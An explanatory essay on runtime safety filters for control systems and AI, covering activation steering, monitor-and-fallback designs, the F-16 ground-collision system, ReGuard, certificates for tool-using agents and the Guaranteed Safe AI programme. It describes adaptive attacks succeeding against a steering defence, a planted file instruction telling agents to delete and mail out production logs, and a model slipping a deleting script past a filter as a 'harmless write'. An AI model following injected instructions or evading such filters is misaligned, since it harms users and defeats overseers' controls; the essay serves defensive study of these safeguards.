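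It is harder to tell how much of this is due to control theory. The alarm experiment separates detection from correction, and another experiment compares curved boundaries with flat ones, but neither compares the barrier condition with the natural baseline, a fixed-size push up the classifier's gradient.

There are also reasons to discount the near-zero figures. The HarmBench classifier supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so any kind of harm it fails to detect is missing from both. The adaptive attack still succeeded on Gemma about half the time, with wide variation between training runs, although no standard attack did. Qwen lost almost half its mathematics score, which does not fit the paper's summary that performance held up. SaP and the two fixed-direction methods did the same damage to that model.

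The strength α can be changed while the system runs. On Qwen2-1.5B, more strength gave the following percentages:

| α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62 | 28 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 57 | 28 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 29 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 60 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 77 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

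The theory leaves out limits on the input, but text generation has one in practice. A controller can change activations by any amount, but a large change makes the model useless. If somebody measured how large a change a model tolerates and added that limit to the quadratic program, as engineers do with the strength of the brakes, some classifiers would fail the test for a barrier function, and passing it would be informative again.

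Another experiment shows how little the certificate contributes to the result. Tran and colleagues trained 14 separate barriers, each on one category of harm, and applied them to Qwen2-1.5B. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8 per cent to an average of 4.7 per cent with a single barrier, and to 0.9 per cent with all 14 merged. They set κ to 0.01 for the merger, which by their formula makes B about 264 (100 × ln 14) lower than the average of the 14 barriers. Unless the barriers' values run into the hundreds, the merged safe set is therefore empty, and the theorem about staying inside it guarantees nothing. In effect, the rule pushes the activations along the average of the 14 gradients whenever one barrier is negative, and that was enough to remove most of the harmful answers.

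## Safety monitors with a fallback, from aircraft to AI agents

BarrierSteer pushes a language model's activations in a safer direction without determining whether the text can still be made safe. Engineers of aircraft and robots, by contrast, often design an escape manoeuvre first, then let another controller operate freely for as long as the manoeuvre would still succeed.

### Monitor, fallback and switch

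Hsu and colleagues define a safety filter by three parts. The fallback policy is a backup controller whose only task is to avoid failure. The monitor approves a proposed action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. The intervention scheme determines what the system does when the monitor rejects an action. In the simplest scheme, the fallback takes over. Another scheme, used with barrier functions, solves a quadratic program to find the permitted action closest to the rejected one.

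For the braking car, the fallback is full braking. Suppose the driver holds 20 m/s, a speed from which the car needs 40 m to stop, and the monitor checks ten times a second. When the car is 43 m from the wall, another tenth of a second at this speed would leave 41 m, so the monitor approves. At 41 m, the same action would leave only 39 m, so the monitor brakes instead and the car stops 1 m from the wall. The braking is sure to work because the monitor had checked one step earlier that the car could stop within 41 m.

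Hsu and colleagues proved that this reasoning holds in general. If the fallback passes the monitor's check at the start, the filtered system stays safe forever, whatever the main controller proposes. The main controller can be a careless driver or an untested neural network, and the filter's designers don't need to know its task. The fallback must remain available, but it may never have to act.

A weak fallback makes the filter intrusive. If the backup brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter has to step in twice as early. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 4 m. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists requirements for safe switching, including enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, and rules for handing control back without constantly switching back and forth.

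A filter can sometimes work without the full state. Hsu and colleagues prove this for a robot among stationary obstacles that it has not mapped. The robot treats space as free only if it has seen that the space is clear, and it may move only if it could stop within that space. A driver who can see 30 m of clear road may therefore travel at up to 17 m/s without knowing where the wall is. The proof does not cover moving obstacles such as pedestrians. If a filter assumes the worst about everyone nearby, it may reject every useful action, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

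### An F-16 with an unconscious pilot

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the system for performance and a simple, trusted one takes over when safety requires it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) treats Simplex as one type of "run time assurance", the aerospace term for safety filtering.

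The approach saves a great deal of verification. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but this work gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when they replace the main controller. In commercial aviation, designers have to deal with any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody could test a neural network in flight for long enough to establish a rate that low.

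Hobbs and colleagues open with an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 was turning at nearly nine times normal gravity when he passed out. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

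The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists three F-22s saved in addition to the 12 F-16s. The pages probably date from different times, which would explain the different counts. The F-35 has also had the system since 2019, and the F-16 version is still being upgraded, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

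Auto GCAS has most of what a safety certificate requires. The failure set is the ground, and the system has a map of it. The aircraft measures its position and speed, engineers understand well how an F-16 flies, and the fallback is a manoeuvre they have tested in flight. The main controller is the pilot, who does not have to be reliable and can even be unconscious.

The monitor also has to wait before intervening, since fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. The first save came during a steep strafing attack, and the programme's manager told Air Force Magazine that the system engaged "at the very last possible second". Popular Science reported two later cases over Nevada in which it engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped finish the recovery.

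None of this guarantees safety in every case. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for three quarters of F-16 deaths. The saves show that the fallback works in real emergencies, but counting them leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

### Shields for a learner

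*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Its filter, called a shield, protects the learner during and after training.

The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. It can express an ordinary failure set, such as all states in which a water tank holds less than one litre, as well as rules about sequences, such as that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A program turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whatever the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open. Once that information is added to the state, breaking the rule means entering a forbidden state, just as crashing does.

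The program then solves a game between the system and its environment, much as reachability analysis does, but with a finite number of states. It finds every state from which the environment could force a violation and forbids the actions that lead there. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the learner choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe.

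To solve the game, the designer needs a model of the environment, though a coarse one will do. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything the real environment might do. Suppose a model of the braking car divides gaps into bands of 10 m and speeds into bands of 5 m/s. A car 39 m from the wall at 16 m/s needs only 26 m to stop. But it falls in the same bands as a car 30 m away at 20 m/s, which can't stop in time, so the shield must keep the car out of both states. Finer bands would reduce the unnecessary caution but make the game larger.

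A coarse model is easier to supply than exact dynamics, and the learner can be almost any kind. But somebody still has to know the environment well enough to be sure the model leaves nothing out. For a car this means knowing the minimum braking force, while for a conversation it would mean listing everything a user might do next.

### Refusal as a fallback

Developers of language models use "guardrail" to mean a check on a model's inputs or outputs during use. An input guardrail rejects dangerous prompts, and an output guardrail stops dangerous replies before anyone sees them. Most guardrails have a monitor but no recovery policy, so the system refuses to continue when the monitor raises an alarm.

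When a chatbot is asked how to build a bomb, refusal is a good fallback, because doing nothing keeps it out of the failure set. For an agent in the middle of a task, doing nothing may itself cause a failure. If the agent has shut down an old server and not yet started the replacement, stopping leaves the service down. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed.

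Refusal can be a poor choice in conversation too. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help heating food. If the chatbot says to fetch a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. A refusal would leave the child to guess, whereas telling the child to use a microwave-safe bowl would remove the danger and still help. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a system must work out how to mitigate danger as well as detect it.

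Another solution is to design the system so that it stays safe when the model does not respond. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model acts only as a slow supervisor of a power grid, vehicle or group of robots. The model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the system stable. If the model does not answer in time, the previous settings stay in force. Wrong answers are harder to handle. Du and Chan treat them as disturbances of limited size, but they call their stability argument "a design template, not a theorem" and describe the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

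### ReGuard

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), a guardrail with its own fallback. It is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, that they trained to avoid failure in a simulator. The simulator describes the situation in text, and ReGuard answers with an action. Failure depends on what happens next in the simulated world, such as a collision, not on whether the text looks harmful. The barrier functions for text, by contrast, relied on a classifier's score.

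Training uses the discounted safety equation from reachability analysis. It turns the language model's score for each possible next token into an estimate of how close the system will come to failure if the model writes that token and then does its best. The same scores supply both parts of the filter:

1. If the score of the agent's proposed action is positive, the action goes ahead.
2. If it is zero or negative, ReGuard takes over and picks the action with the highest score.

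ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so it can guard agents other than the one it trained with.

In the main test, a simulated car moves at a constant speed past two round obstacles. Every half second, the model has to choose between left, straight on and right. The car has no brakes, so stopping is not an option. Pandya and colleagues first let each fallback policy drive the whole way, and compared ReGuard with general-purpose models and with other trained policies:

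| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model rewarded for copying that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model rewarded by another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard failed 5.6 percentage points more often than the policy with the true state, which is a modest gap for a small model that has to read its position from a paragraph of text. The better policy still failed in 13.2 per cent of runs, which suggests that failure was unavoidable from some starting positions or that the policy's training was imperfect. The second row shows that a language model can learn to drive well from single actions if a reliable judge scores them. Most real tasks have no such judge, and the fourth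 row shows the result of using a language model instead.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. For each proposed action, Pandya and colleagues checked whether ReGuard's fallback could keep the car safe if the action went ahead. The monitor had approved 44 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed, although approval is supposed to mean that the fallback will work. Hsu and colleagues' theorem assumes that approval does mean this, so it does not apply to ReGuard.

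ReGuard's judgements of whether any safe action existed agreed almost perfectly with those of the policy that had the true state, and it wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of the actions from which the best available policy could have recovered. The 56 per cent is therefore not the share of all dangerous situations that it recognises. The monitor was accurate about what a very good driver could do, but it overestimated what its own fallback could do. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 92 per cent of the actions that its fallback could not recover from, but also 94 per cent of those from which the best policy could have recovered.

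Hsu and colleagues describe a way to restore the safety guarantee for robots with learned fallbacks. Before each action, the monitor simulates the fallback and approves the action only if every simulated path ends safely. The guarantee holds if the simulation covers everything that can happen. Such a simulation would be feasible for a shopping cart, whose total is simple arithmetic, but not for a conversation with a person.

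### Warnings that come too late

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on three open models driving the car. For comparison, they trained a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a guardrail from Meta, to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. When this monitor raised an alarm, the simulation stopped.

The LlamaGuard version had the lowest failure rate, but only because the run ended before the crash, when a real car would have kept moving. The LlamaGuard version reached the goal no more often than the unguarded models, while ReGuard reached it most often with all three models.

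They also gave the LlamaGuard monitor a real fallback, the policy in the second row of the table. That policy reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove the whole way, but it barely helped as a fallback. The monitor looked only one action ahead, so, like the one-second prediction for the braking car, it often raised the alarm too late for any policy to prevent the crash. A good monitor and a good fallback can make a poor filter if the monitor was not designed for that fallback.

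The second environment was a simulated shop, where the agent had to bring a cart under a budget of 50 dollars by removing at most five items before checkout. This task also has doomed states, because an agent that wastes its removals on cheap items can no longer get under the limit. Training raised the small model behind ReGuard from five successes to seven on eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training for the task. Pandya and colleagues suggest that models may recover well without such training on tasks that are common in web data.

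In the third environment, ReGuard could only give advice. A larger language model played a human driver, either an ordinary one or one who did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent. ReGuard spoke up when its monitor judged the driver's intended action unsafe:

| Simulated driver | Failures without advice | Failures with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
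| Heeds only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

A fallback that acts through another person is only as dependable as that person's response. ReGuard failed with the second driver in more than half of the runs, even though the test made its job easier than it would be in practice. The policy with the true state gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so it only had to persuade the driver to follow that choice. Its instructions also said that the second driver would respond only to urgency.

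Its equation handles such uncertainty less strictly than classical reachability does, averaging over what might happen next instead of taking the worst case. This makes no difference for the simulated car, which always responds to steering in the same way. With people, however, averaging can hide a rare but disastrous reaction. Pandya and colleagues mention the worst-case version but do not use it, and they offer no formal guarantee.

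Training also needs a simulator that reports failures correctly, which few agent tasks have. ReGuard took 66 hours to train on one graphics card for the driving task and 150 hours for the shop, and each version enforces one fixed specification. Newer models have superseded all the ones tested, so the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 are weak evidence of how well a current model would drive. The finding about late warnings depends less on the model, because once a car is too close, even a skilled driver can't prevent a crash.

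### A certificate from an agent's logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) recovers a real guarantee by aiming only to limit the probability that a task ends in a specified irreversible harm, such as the deletion of a protected file. Its filter sits between the language model and the model's tools, and does not try to judge text or predict what the model will do.

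An agent's full state includes its whole transcript. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, for example whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has permission to write. Tool calls fall into a small number of types. One of these, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the task. The method then has four steps:

1. For each combination of state and call, the engineer lists every state that could follow.
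2. A program counts in the agent's logs how often each of them did follow, and works out a range of probabilities consistent with the counts.
3. It computes the highest probability of harm within a fixed number of calls, assuming that the agent always makes the worst permitted call and that the true probabilities are the worst in the range.
4. If the result is over the chosen risk limit, it forbids one call in one state and repeats the calculation. It prefers to forbid calls that the task doesn't need.

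The third step is a version of the safety game. If V̄ₖ(s) is the highest probability of harm from state s with k calls left, then

V̄ₖ(s) = maxₐ max_q Σ q(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′),

where a ranges over the permitted calls, q over the plausible probabilities and s′ over the possible next states. V̄ is 1 after harm has occurred and 0 after HALT.

The range of probabilities depends on the number of observations n, the number of possible next states k for that call, the number R of combinations of state and call, and the accepted chance δ that some range is wrong. The estimated and true distributions then differ by at most

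β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where the difference is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose a call either works or does harm, R is 200 and δ is 0.05. After 1,000 logged calls without harm, the true probability of harm could still be as high as 6.7 per cent. After 10,000 it could be 2.1 per cent, and an agent that repeated the call ten times could then do harm with a probability of 19 per cent. To keep ten calls within a limit of 5 per cent, the logs would have to contain about 170,000 harmless ones. For calls whose outcome is certain, the engineer can list a single next state, and no data are necessary.

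Ordinary logs can produce misleading statistics because an agent's actions depend on what happened before, so the number of observations is related to their content. For instance, an agent that abandons a tool after its first error leaves fewer records of tools that failed early. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number of observations for each combination before looking at the logs, then use exactly that many, starting with the earliest. If the logs contain too few, the program constrains the probabilities using only the engineer's list. Missing data can therefore make the filter stricter but can't invalidate the certificate.

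### What the certificate assumes

With confidence 1 − δ, every agent that obeys the filter stays within the risk limit, however it chooses its calls. The guarantee is worst-case about the language model and probabilistic about its environment. An operator can therefore install a new model without new calculations, as an air force can put a different pilot in an F-16. It rests on these assumptions, besides a complete list of next states:

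- The chosen facts and the latest call determine the probabilities of what happens next. Nothing else in the transcript matters.
- Harm is permanent, so the calculation needs to consider only whether it ever occurs.
- HALT is always available and always safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

Assuming that HALT is always safe removes the problem control theory began with, which is that a state can be doomed before any harm has occurred. Under this assumption, the car 30 m from the wall could stop where it is. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that edits files, but it is false for the simulated car without brakes and for the agent that has switched off one server and not yet started another.

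Baheri and Wei checked the certificate on a grid of 49 squares with a hazard in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. With logs from 12,000 episodes and a risk limit of 10 per cent, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. In 200 repetitions with fresh logs, half of them with fewer episodes, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. But this caution made the filter restrictive, and in the first test it forbade about half of all combinations of state and action.

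A test in a simulated file system was closer to real use. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful agent that had never done anything dangerous. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but a hostile agent restricted only by that filter did harm every time. With the new filter, which forbade about four of the 96 combinations, the hostile agent did no harm. A simple rule against any call seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it forbade 77 combinations.

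The filter detected the dangers in advance because the engineer had listed them. The logs showed only which calls were familiar. Neither the calculation nor the certificate would account for a kind of harm missing from the lists.

Baheri and Wei then put small open language models from the Qwen2.5 family behind the same filter. In about a quarter of episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, it asked the model to try again, and it halted the task after four refusals in a row. These are the results for models that always picked their most likely token:

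| Model | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

No harm occurred in 1,050 filtered episodes across all seven controllers tested, including a scripted one. The 3-billion-parameter model finished more tasks with the filter than without it. It tended to try changing permissions before it had confirmation, and when the filter blocked this, it went back and got the confirmation. Refusal worked as a correction because the model could try again and nothing got worse in the meantime. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the filter halted it.

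These models are old and weak, but that matters less here than it did for ReGuard, since the certificate covers any model that keeps to the permitted calls. A stronger model is more likely to expose gaps in the engineer's description of the tools. For example, if the description treats all "write" calls alike, a model could write a script that deletes files when another program runs it, and the filter would record the call as a harmless write.

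The first assumption is also hard to confirm. Baheri and Wei tested it by checking whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the present one. When they deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected the omission in four of seven cases. The test looks back only one step, and they state that it can show a choice of facts is wrong but can never prove one right.

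They also calculated how much a mistake could add to the risk. If the history can shift the probabilities by a total of η, the risk over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. The file-system tasks lasted up to ten calls and had a risk limit of 5 per cent, so a shift of 0.01 could add as much risk as the entire limit. The largest shift they measured in these tasks was 0.08. It could easily have been due to chance, but a real shift of that size could add up to 40 percentage points to the risk.

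## Guaranteed Safe AI

Baheri and Wei's certificate covers an agent whose world consists of a few yes-or-no facts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want the same kind of guarantee for AI systems that act in the real world. They believe developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to show that those systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

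Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't give enough confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that record becomes less informative if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Better structural theory made bridges safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

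### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts, which the paper's appendix defines formally:

- A world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a collision.
- A verifier V computes or estimates that number, and may return a range.

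The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permitted set, where π is the system's policy. The policy selects actions based on past observations and actions, so it does not require access to the true state.

Suppose the braking car's pads can slow it at an unknown rate between 4 and 5 m/s², and one road in a thousand is icy. Each possible pad strength gives a different distribution in the set, and every distribution includes the one-in-a-thousand chance of ice. The verifier takes the worst case over the pads and the average over the ice. If the crash probability it finds is between 0 and 0.0004, and the limit is 0.001, the car passes. Baheri and Wei's calculation combines the worst case and the average in the same way.

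Each thing that the car's certificate needed has a counterpart:

| Control certificate | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | World model |
| Bound on disturbances | The set of distributions in the world model |
| Knowledge of the state | The world model's observations |
| Failure set | Safety specification, with a permitted probability |
| Enough control authority | Implicit: if no policy can avoid failure, none passes |
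| Proof that the conditions hold | Verifier |

A fallback controller is not part of the definition, but Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one for any system that is unsafe to switch off.

The definition is looser than control theory's in that it allows estimates that become correct only as computing time grows without limit. Such an estimate may be wrong by any amount when the computation stops.

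### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
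| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | Logic, with neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using internal states |
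| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same coverage, with likely failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

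They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Most of the learned methods described so far would rank low. The world model that Nakamura and colleagues trained on camera images is at level 1, and BarrierSteer's trials against published attacks count as a verifier at about level 2. Baheri and Wei's certificate would reach roughly level 3 for its model and specification, and level 9 for its verifier.

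Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-made models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since engineers measure a braking rate of 5 m/s² rather than derive it from the laws of physics. Level 5 is also narrower than its rank suggests, because a guarantee that holds in every possible world can only concern the system's own outputs, such as a ban on printing a certain password.

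### A self-driving car with a rulebook

One of the paper's worked applications is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, so that avoiding a pedestrian can outrank staying in lane. The world model is a set of scenarios, each of which models the car's parts, the other road users, the road and the weather. Experts write some of these models, and developers train others on data.

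During the drive, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over that meets a smaller core specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This is the filter design from aviation, except that the monitors here check for errors in the model as well as for dangerous actions.

The backup can restrict the car even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the main system assumes braking of at least 5 m/s² and the backup assumes only 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, the backup needs 400/6, or about 67 m, to stop. If the monitor might detect a slippery road at any moment, the car must start braking 67 m from the wall, even though 40 m is enough on a good road. The car can brake later only if the monitor gives early warning, for example from a temperature sensor.

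### Models of people and cells

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model outside engineering. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data on the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

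The hardest case is another of the paper's applications, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proofs require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

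Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that a model can be conservative instead of complete. For instance, it can represent a person's behaviour as a set of possible actions, without probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. Control engineers already treat disturbances this way, and it works when the set is small. A car at 10 m/s takes two seconds to stop, and a pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers 6 m in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within 6 m of its path, which is practical on a country road but not on a shopping street. A chatbot's users could do so many things that requiring safety for all of them would rule out most useful answers.

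A narrower specification may avoid the need for the missing science. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof is feasible for a machine that compares each order with a fixed list, because the comparison requires no theory of disease. But such a machine gives no protection against dangerous sequences that are not on the list, which the broader screening system was supposed to catch.

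Dalrymple and colleagues also offer two general replies. One is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's model may also be too opaque for anyone to audit.

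The other reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, and it is an advantage because regulators and the public can challenge written assumptions. But a road test requires less knowledge of the world, although it supports a weaker claim. Because it uses real pedestrians and tyres, it can provide evidence about things that nobody knows how to model.

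### Harm as a formula

A proof also needs a written definition of what must not happen. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, this would mean defining "harmful". Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point based on causal models, which describe how outcomes would have differed if someone had acted differently. Each outcome gets a utility from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default utility representing what is normal there. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

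Suppose a chatbot recommends two tablets to a patient with kidney disease. The patient becomes ill, an outcome with a utility of 0.4. If the chatbot had asked about other illnesses first, the utility would have been 0.9. With a default of 0.8, the advice caused harm. If the default is how patients with this disease usually fare, say 0.3, the same advice caused no harm. The formula is precise, but its result depends on the default, which somebody has to choose for every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

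They also warn against using measurable substitutes for harm, because a substitute may match people's judgements in ordinary cases but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical.

The best reply is again to narrow the claim. Engineers can specify what a whole system must do without specifying each part. "The car hits nobody" is easy to define, even though nobody can define in general what it means for the car's network to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This works where the harm is physical and local, but not for advice, persuasion or economic decisions, where people disagree about which outcomes count as harm.

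### When the model is wrong

Even with a good specification, the proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues propose quantifying the remaining uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a controller that acts ten times a second, an error rate of one in a million per step gives at least a 96 per cent chance of staying safe for an hour, but only 42 per cent for a day. To reach 99 per cent for a day, the error rate ε has to be about one in 86 million. Engineers can't derive that rate mathematically. To support it at 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 300 days of driving without an error, assuming errors are independent. The guarantee then depends on the kind of long road test that the proof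 was meant to improve on.

A shorter horizon helps with part of this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The verifier then has less to prove, but the specification for each period must require the system to end in the safe set. Otherwise the period could end with the car too close to the wall to stop.

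Monitoring can catch a wrong model only if the error shows in time. Worn brake pads behave normally in gentle braking, so the difference first appears when the car brakes fully, and by then it is too late to avoid the wall. To find out earlier, the car would have to brake hard while it still had room to spare. Some systems can't be tested this way without causing harm.

### ARIA's change of plan

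In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of ambitious research, backed the proposal with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's co-authors, has since taken over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

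The plan had three parts: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to build the gatekeeper workflow; and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on the applications.

In 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before the application deadline for a single £18 million grant. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It then dropped the planned second phase, which would have applied the work to physical systems,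 and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, was that powerful dual-use AI had become openly available, contrary to the hope behind the gatekeeper. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

The programme has so far produced mostly theory and groundwork. ARIA funded 22 theory projects and had marked at least seven of them as closed on its *Funded projects* page by September 2026. Together, the projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and certificates. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on how Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system combine. An applied team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes,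 and is now working with industrial partners.

In late 2026 ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to apply the aviation engineers' combination of main controller, monitor and backup to power grids and medical devices.

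ARIA attributed its change of plan to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so the change does not show that the critics were right about world models. Still, ARIA postponed the work that needs models of the physical world. The guarantee also now applies to the software that an AI writes rather than to the AI's actions.

### Proofs written by AI

Control theory's demands are easiest to meet in software. The state is the contents of the computer's memory, the processor's instructions determine the dynamics, and the disturbance is whatever input an attacker sends. A typical specification is that a program never writes outside its allotted memory, which closely resembles Lamport's rule about the full buffer. Proofs of such properties used to take experts years.

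That cost has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody has to read them or trust the AI that wrote them because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, and people can inspect that program.

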